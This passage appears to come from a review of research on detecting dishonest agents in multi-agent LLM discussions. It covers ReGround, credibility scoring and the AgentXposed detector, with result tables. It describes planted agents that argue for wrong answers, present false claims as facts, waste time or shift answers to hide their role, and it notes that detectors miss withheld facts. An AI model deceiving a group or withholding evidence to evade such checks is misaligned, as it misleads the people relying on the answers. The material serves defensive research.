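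A group can answer a question correctly from a record that contains false facts, because one question uses only some of the facts. False facts appeared in 61% to 72% of the explanations for wrong answers, but in only 14% to 19% of those for right answers. The researchers took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but the record still contained false facts, and asked for a full plan covering diagnosis, risks, treatment and next steps. A judge model rated 43% of these plans as inconsistent with plans based on the true description. In one case, the true description and the false record both led to the right answer about a hormone deficiency, but the false record changed the wider diagnosis from a genetic syndrome to type 1 diabetes. The 43% is hard to interpret exactly because the paper does not report how often two plans based on the same true description disagree.

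Discussion seems to hide the source of a false claim. When a model read the agents' original notes instead of their opinions after discussion, it named the right agent 74.6% of the time. Agents revise their opinions after reading each other's, so a false claim can spread to several opinions and a true objection can disappear. Yan and colleagues found that agents kept repeating a liar's testimony after the liar had left. They recommend that systems separate first-hand evidence from repetition and check where each claim came from. Saving every agent's first statement would be an easy way to start.

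One dishonest agent might not cause all the damage that OffQuery measures. In a further test with GPT-4o on 723 medical cases, the researchers varied which evidence was false.

| False evidence | Score on shared facts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 87.8% |
| One agent's private notes | 54.6% | 77.2% |
| The shared briefing | 30.1% | 70.8% |
| Both | 27.3% | 66.9% |

The misleading agent alone lowered the score on shared facts by only 3.4 points, although it lowered the group's share of right answers by 10.6 points. The false briefing caused most of the drop in the shared-facts score. Groups with no false evidence also lost many facts, scoring well below the 88.2% that the true description itself gets on this measure.

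The misleading agents received false notes and passed them on, so they were not misreporting on purpose. A deliberate liar could leave out any detail the other agents could contradict.

### How ReGround checks and repairs the record

The researchers' remedy, ReGround, replaces open discussion with a fixed procedure:

1. Each agent lists the facts in its private notes. The shared briefing plays no part yet, because it may be false.
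2. A model picks the two agents whose facts contradict each other most strongly.
3. The other agents supply evidence for and against each of the two. A judge model decides which one is more likely to be wrong, and that agent becomes a suspect. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has three suspects.
4. The system treats the facts from all the other agents as reliable and scores each suspect from 1 to 5 for consistency with them. It then names one suspect as the misleading agent and clears the other two.
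5. It splits the shared briefing into single facts and keeps only those that the trusted agents' evidence supports.
6. It writes a new record from the surviving facts and uses it to answer the question.

| Measure | Standard discussion | ReGround | Reference with full information | Average relative gain from ReGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the misleading agent | 14.3% | 58.1% | 74.6% | 309.0% |
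| Score on shared facts | 43.1% | 73.8% | 87.9% | 82.9% |
| Right answers | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.3% | 17.6% |

The relative gains are averages of 21 separate percentages, so combinations with low starting scores count more heavily. On one set of medical cases, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, a relative gain of 80.5%, while GPT-5's rose from 86.2% to 88.9%, a relative gain of 3.1%. Overall, ReGround added 8.9 percentage points to accuracy and about 31 points to the score on shared facts. With GPT-4o, it also processed less text than standard discussion.

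In 20 of the 21 combinations, ReGround identified the misleading agent less often than a single model that read all the original notes. Its main contribution is therefore repairing the record, and better identification would make that repair more effective. When the researchers told the GPT-4o version which agent was misleading, its accuracy on one medical set rose from 66.1% to 83.7%.

The main test also makes identification easier than it would be in practice. The instructions state that there is a misleading agent, and the system must name exactly one. The true notes all come from a single consistent description, so a strong contradiction almost always involves the false evidence. Outside the test, honest forecasters often contradict one another because they rely on different polls, experts or assumptions.

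Step 5 also has a drawback, because the system discards any fact in the briefing that nobody can confirm, even if it is true. This is sensible when the briefing is probably corrupt, but it would harm a group whose briefing contains an important fact from a reliable outside source.

The researchers tried two harder versions with GPT-4o, each on 200 medical cases. With three misleading agents, accuracy rose from 45.2% under standard discussion to 60.8% with ReGround. When every agent had some false statements, ReGround judged individual statements instead of agents, and accuracy rose from 26.4%, about what guessing would achieve, to 49.7%. These gains are useful, but the paper reports only how often the final answers were right, not how well ReGround found the false evidence. In the first version, ReGround treated all three of its suspects as misleading, which matched the actual number of misleading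 agents.

### Learning whom to trust from past answers

ReGround treats each case separately, but a group that answers many questions can also use its members' track records. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) give each agent a credibility score that determines how much its answer counts. Unlike the influence limiter, their method has no proven limit on the total damage an adversary can do.

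Every agent starts with the same score, for example 0.5. After each question, the group receives a reward between −1 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one, and the system estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer. The published formula is

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η is a learning rate.

If the agents answer separately, the system can estimate each agent's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method calculates how much adding the agent's answer to each possible subgroup of the others changes the reward, then takes a weighted average of those changes. This is impractical when agents talk to one another, because removing one agent would change what the others say. In that case, a judge model reads the discussion and divides the credit or blame among the agents.

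The paper's worked examples fit a slightly different formula, with η at about 0.1, in which an agent's score changes only if it contributed more or less than an equal share. In a group of five, an agent that bears 40% of the blame for a wrong answer then loses 2% of its score, so it would take about 34 such answers to lose half of it. That may be acceptable for a system that answers hundreds of questions a day, but it is too slow for a panel that forecasts a few elections a year.

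The main experiments used five copies of a small model, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. The table shows accuracy with and without the credibility scores when randomly chosen pairs of agents exchanged messages and a coordinating model then wrote the group's answer.

| Model | School mathematics, without scores | School mathematics, with scores | Multiple-choice mathematics, without scores | Multiple-choice mathematics, with scores |
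|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5% | 47.5% | 20.5% | 35.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 6.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 65.0% | 75.5% | 17.5% | 43.0% |

Credibility scores helped every model on both tasks, although most of the agents were dishonest. But guessing on the four-option multiple-choice questions would be right 25% of the time, and Mistral stayed below that even with the scores. In another test on these questions, accuracy stayed at about 31% whether the group had one dishonest agent or four. That is only slightly better than guessing, though Ebrahimi and colleagues present the stability as a strength.

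A simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring on school mathematics. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in estimating agents' contributions to mathematical reasoning, which sometimes gave dishonest agents too much weight. Majority voting came second to credibility scoring on the multiple-choice questions, which is surprisingly good given that three of the five agents were supposed to give wrong answers. The researchers note that the dishonest agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, perhaps to hide their role or perhaps because the honest agents persuaded them. Either way, they were easier to counter than agents that keep to a false claim. Credibility scoring also did better than the rival methods with four dishonest agents out of five, but in that test it arranged its agents in order of credibility while the rival methods used an unordered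 chain, so the order may account for part of the advantage.

The method depends on accurate feedback. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the agents, normally judged the answers. When Llama 3.2 replaced it, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. On 50 programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, although it had a correct solution and tests to compare with. A single agent solved 32% of these problems before any discussion, while groups with credibility scores solved 16% or less. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge can grade the answers reliably, it may be simpler to have the judge answer the questions.

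A forecasting group can avoid this problem by waiting for outcomes, but then it learns nothing about an agent until the questions resolve. Outcomes also show only whether the forecast was good, so the group still needs a way to decide which agent was responsible for a bad one.

### Looking for suspicious behaviour

Another approach is to study how agents behave. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built AgentXposed, a detector that needs only the agents' roles and messages. A model first rates each agent from 0 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty and agreeableness, and updates the ratings as the discussion continues. If an agent's ratings shift by more than one point on average, the system questions it with prompts modelled on a police interrogation method and rates it again.

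The planted agents tried to harm the group while appearing helpful. Some argued for worse answers, some presented false claims as accepted facts, and others changed the subject or wasted time. Xie and colleagues tested the detector on discussions of multiple-choice questions in groups with a coordinator, groups of equals, and hierarchies.

| Planted agent's behaviour | Planted agents that the detector caught | Flags that fell on honest agents |
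|---|---|---|
| Argues for an inferior answer | 74–78% | 16–19% |
| Presents false claims as accepted facts | 66–68% | 21–23% |
| Changes the question | 66–70% | 21–23% |
| Wastes time | 56–64% | 22–25% |

Agents that asserted made-up facts without such disguise were easier to find, with hit rates of up to 95%. The detector also did better than versions that used two other personality schemes. But Xie and colleagues did not compare it with a model that detected deception directly, so it is unclear whether the personality ratings themselves are useful.

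The questions may have made detection easier because they were about public knowledge. In the paper's example, an agent argued that the answer to a history question was the Battle of Uhud instead of the Battle of Badr. A detector that knows the history can see that the agent is defending a wrong answer. Such knowledge would not help it check the engineer's claim that the parts had passed a private inspection.

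The share of flags that fall on honest agents also depends on how common dishonest agents are. The published figures are consistent with 80 planted agents in each setting, which would mean 160 honest agents in the three-role hierarchy. For false claims, the detector caught 54 planted agents and wrongly flagged 14 honest ones, or about 9% of the honest agents. If only five groups in every 100 had a planted agent, the detector would make about three correct flags and 26 false ones at the same rates.

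Removing the flagged agent raised accuracy by around ten percentage points in several settings. In programming tasks, however, removal made groups less accurate, possibly because they lost a useful member. Reminding the flagged agent of its proper task worked better there, raising accuracy by two to four points. A group that is unsure of its suspicion may therefore do better to keep the agent and check its work.

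### Comparing the detectors

| Method | Does it need known answers? | Does it catch silence? | How often does it accuse an honest dissenter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGround | No, but other agents must have evidence against the false claim | Not tested, and its instructions exclude missing information | Not measured for dissenters; it named the wrong agent 41.9% of the time |
| Credibility scoring | Yes, or a judge that can grade past answers | Not tested | Not measured |
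| AgentXposed | No | Not tested for agents that hide evidence | Not measured for dissenters; 16–25% of its flags fell on honest agents |

Peer prediction also works without known answers, but it can penalise an honest agent whose peers share a mistake. Rationality checks on arguments can detect a forecast that conflicts with the forecaster's own votes, but they can't detect an agent that lies consistently in both.

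None of these methods has a good way to detect withheld information. Under ReGround's instructions, missing information is not a contradiction, so the system has nothing to investigate when an agent hides a decisive fact. AgentXposed rates what agents write, but an agent can write a lot without mentioning the fact that matters. Credibility scoring can even reward withholding. In one of the paper's examples, two agents whose contribution was rated at zero gained 2% in credibility after the group answered wrongly, so an agent that caused a wrong answer by withholding a fact could benefit in the same way.

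Treating every omission as suspicious would not solve the problem. In the OffQuery groups with no false evidence, the record scored 30 points below the true description, although nobody was hiding anything. A better test would give one agent a decisive document and compare runs in which it has an incentive to hide the document with runs in which it doesn't. The detector would be shown what each agent had access to.

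Methods that look for conflict put honest dissenters at particular risk. AgentXposed prompts its questioner to explore "patterns of disagreement with consensus", which would describe an engineer who alone knows that the parts are faulty. ReGround instructs its judge not to assume that the majority is right. But the judge gives more weight to several independent pieces of evidence, and two colleagues who read the same reassuring email from the supplier could look like independent sources.

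The harm from a false accusation depends on what the accused agent knows. In the earlier example of five signals, suppose one agent reports "no" and the other four have three "yes" signals and one "no". The right forecast is 0.70 if that agent is honest and 0.927 if it is lying. Excluding it gives 0.845, which improves the expected Brier score if the chance that it is lying is above about 32%. When every group has exactly one misleading agent, 58% of ReGround's accusations are correct, which is above that threshold. If only a quarter of groups had a misleading agent and accuracy within those groups stayed the same, about 15% of accusations would be correct, and excluding the accused would make forecasts worse on average.

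The group needs stronger grounds to exclude an agent with decisive evidence. In the Monad example, one agent's document moved the forecast from 0.96 to 0.01. Wrongly excluding that agent would be as harmful as wrongly believing it, so the group should be more than 50% sure that the agent is lying before it ignores the document. Because so much depends on one source, the group would spend its time better opening the sale page than rating the agent's honesty.
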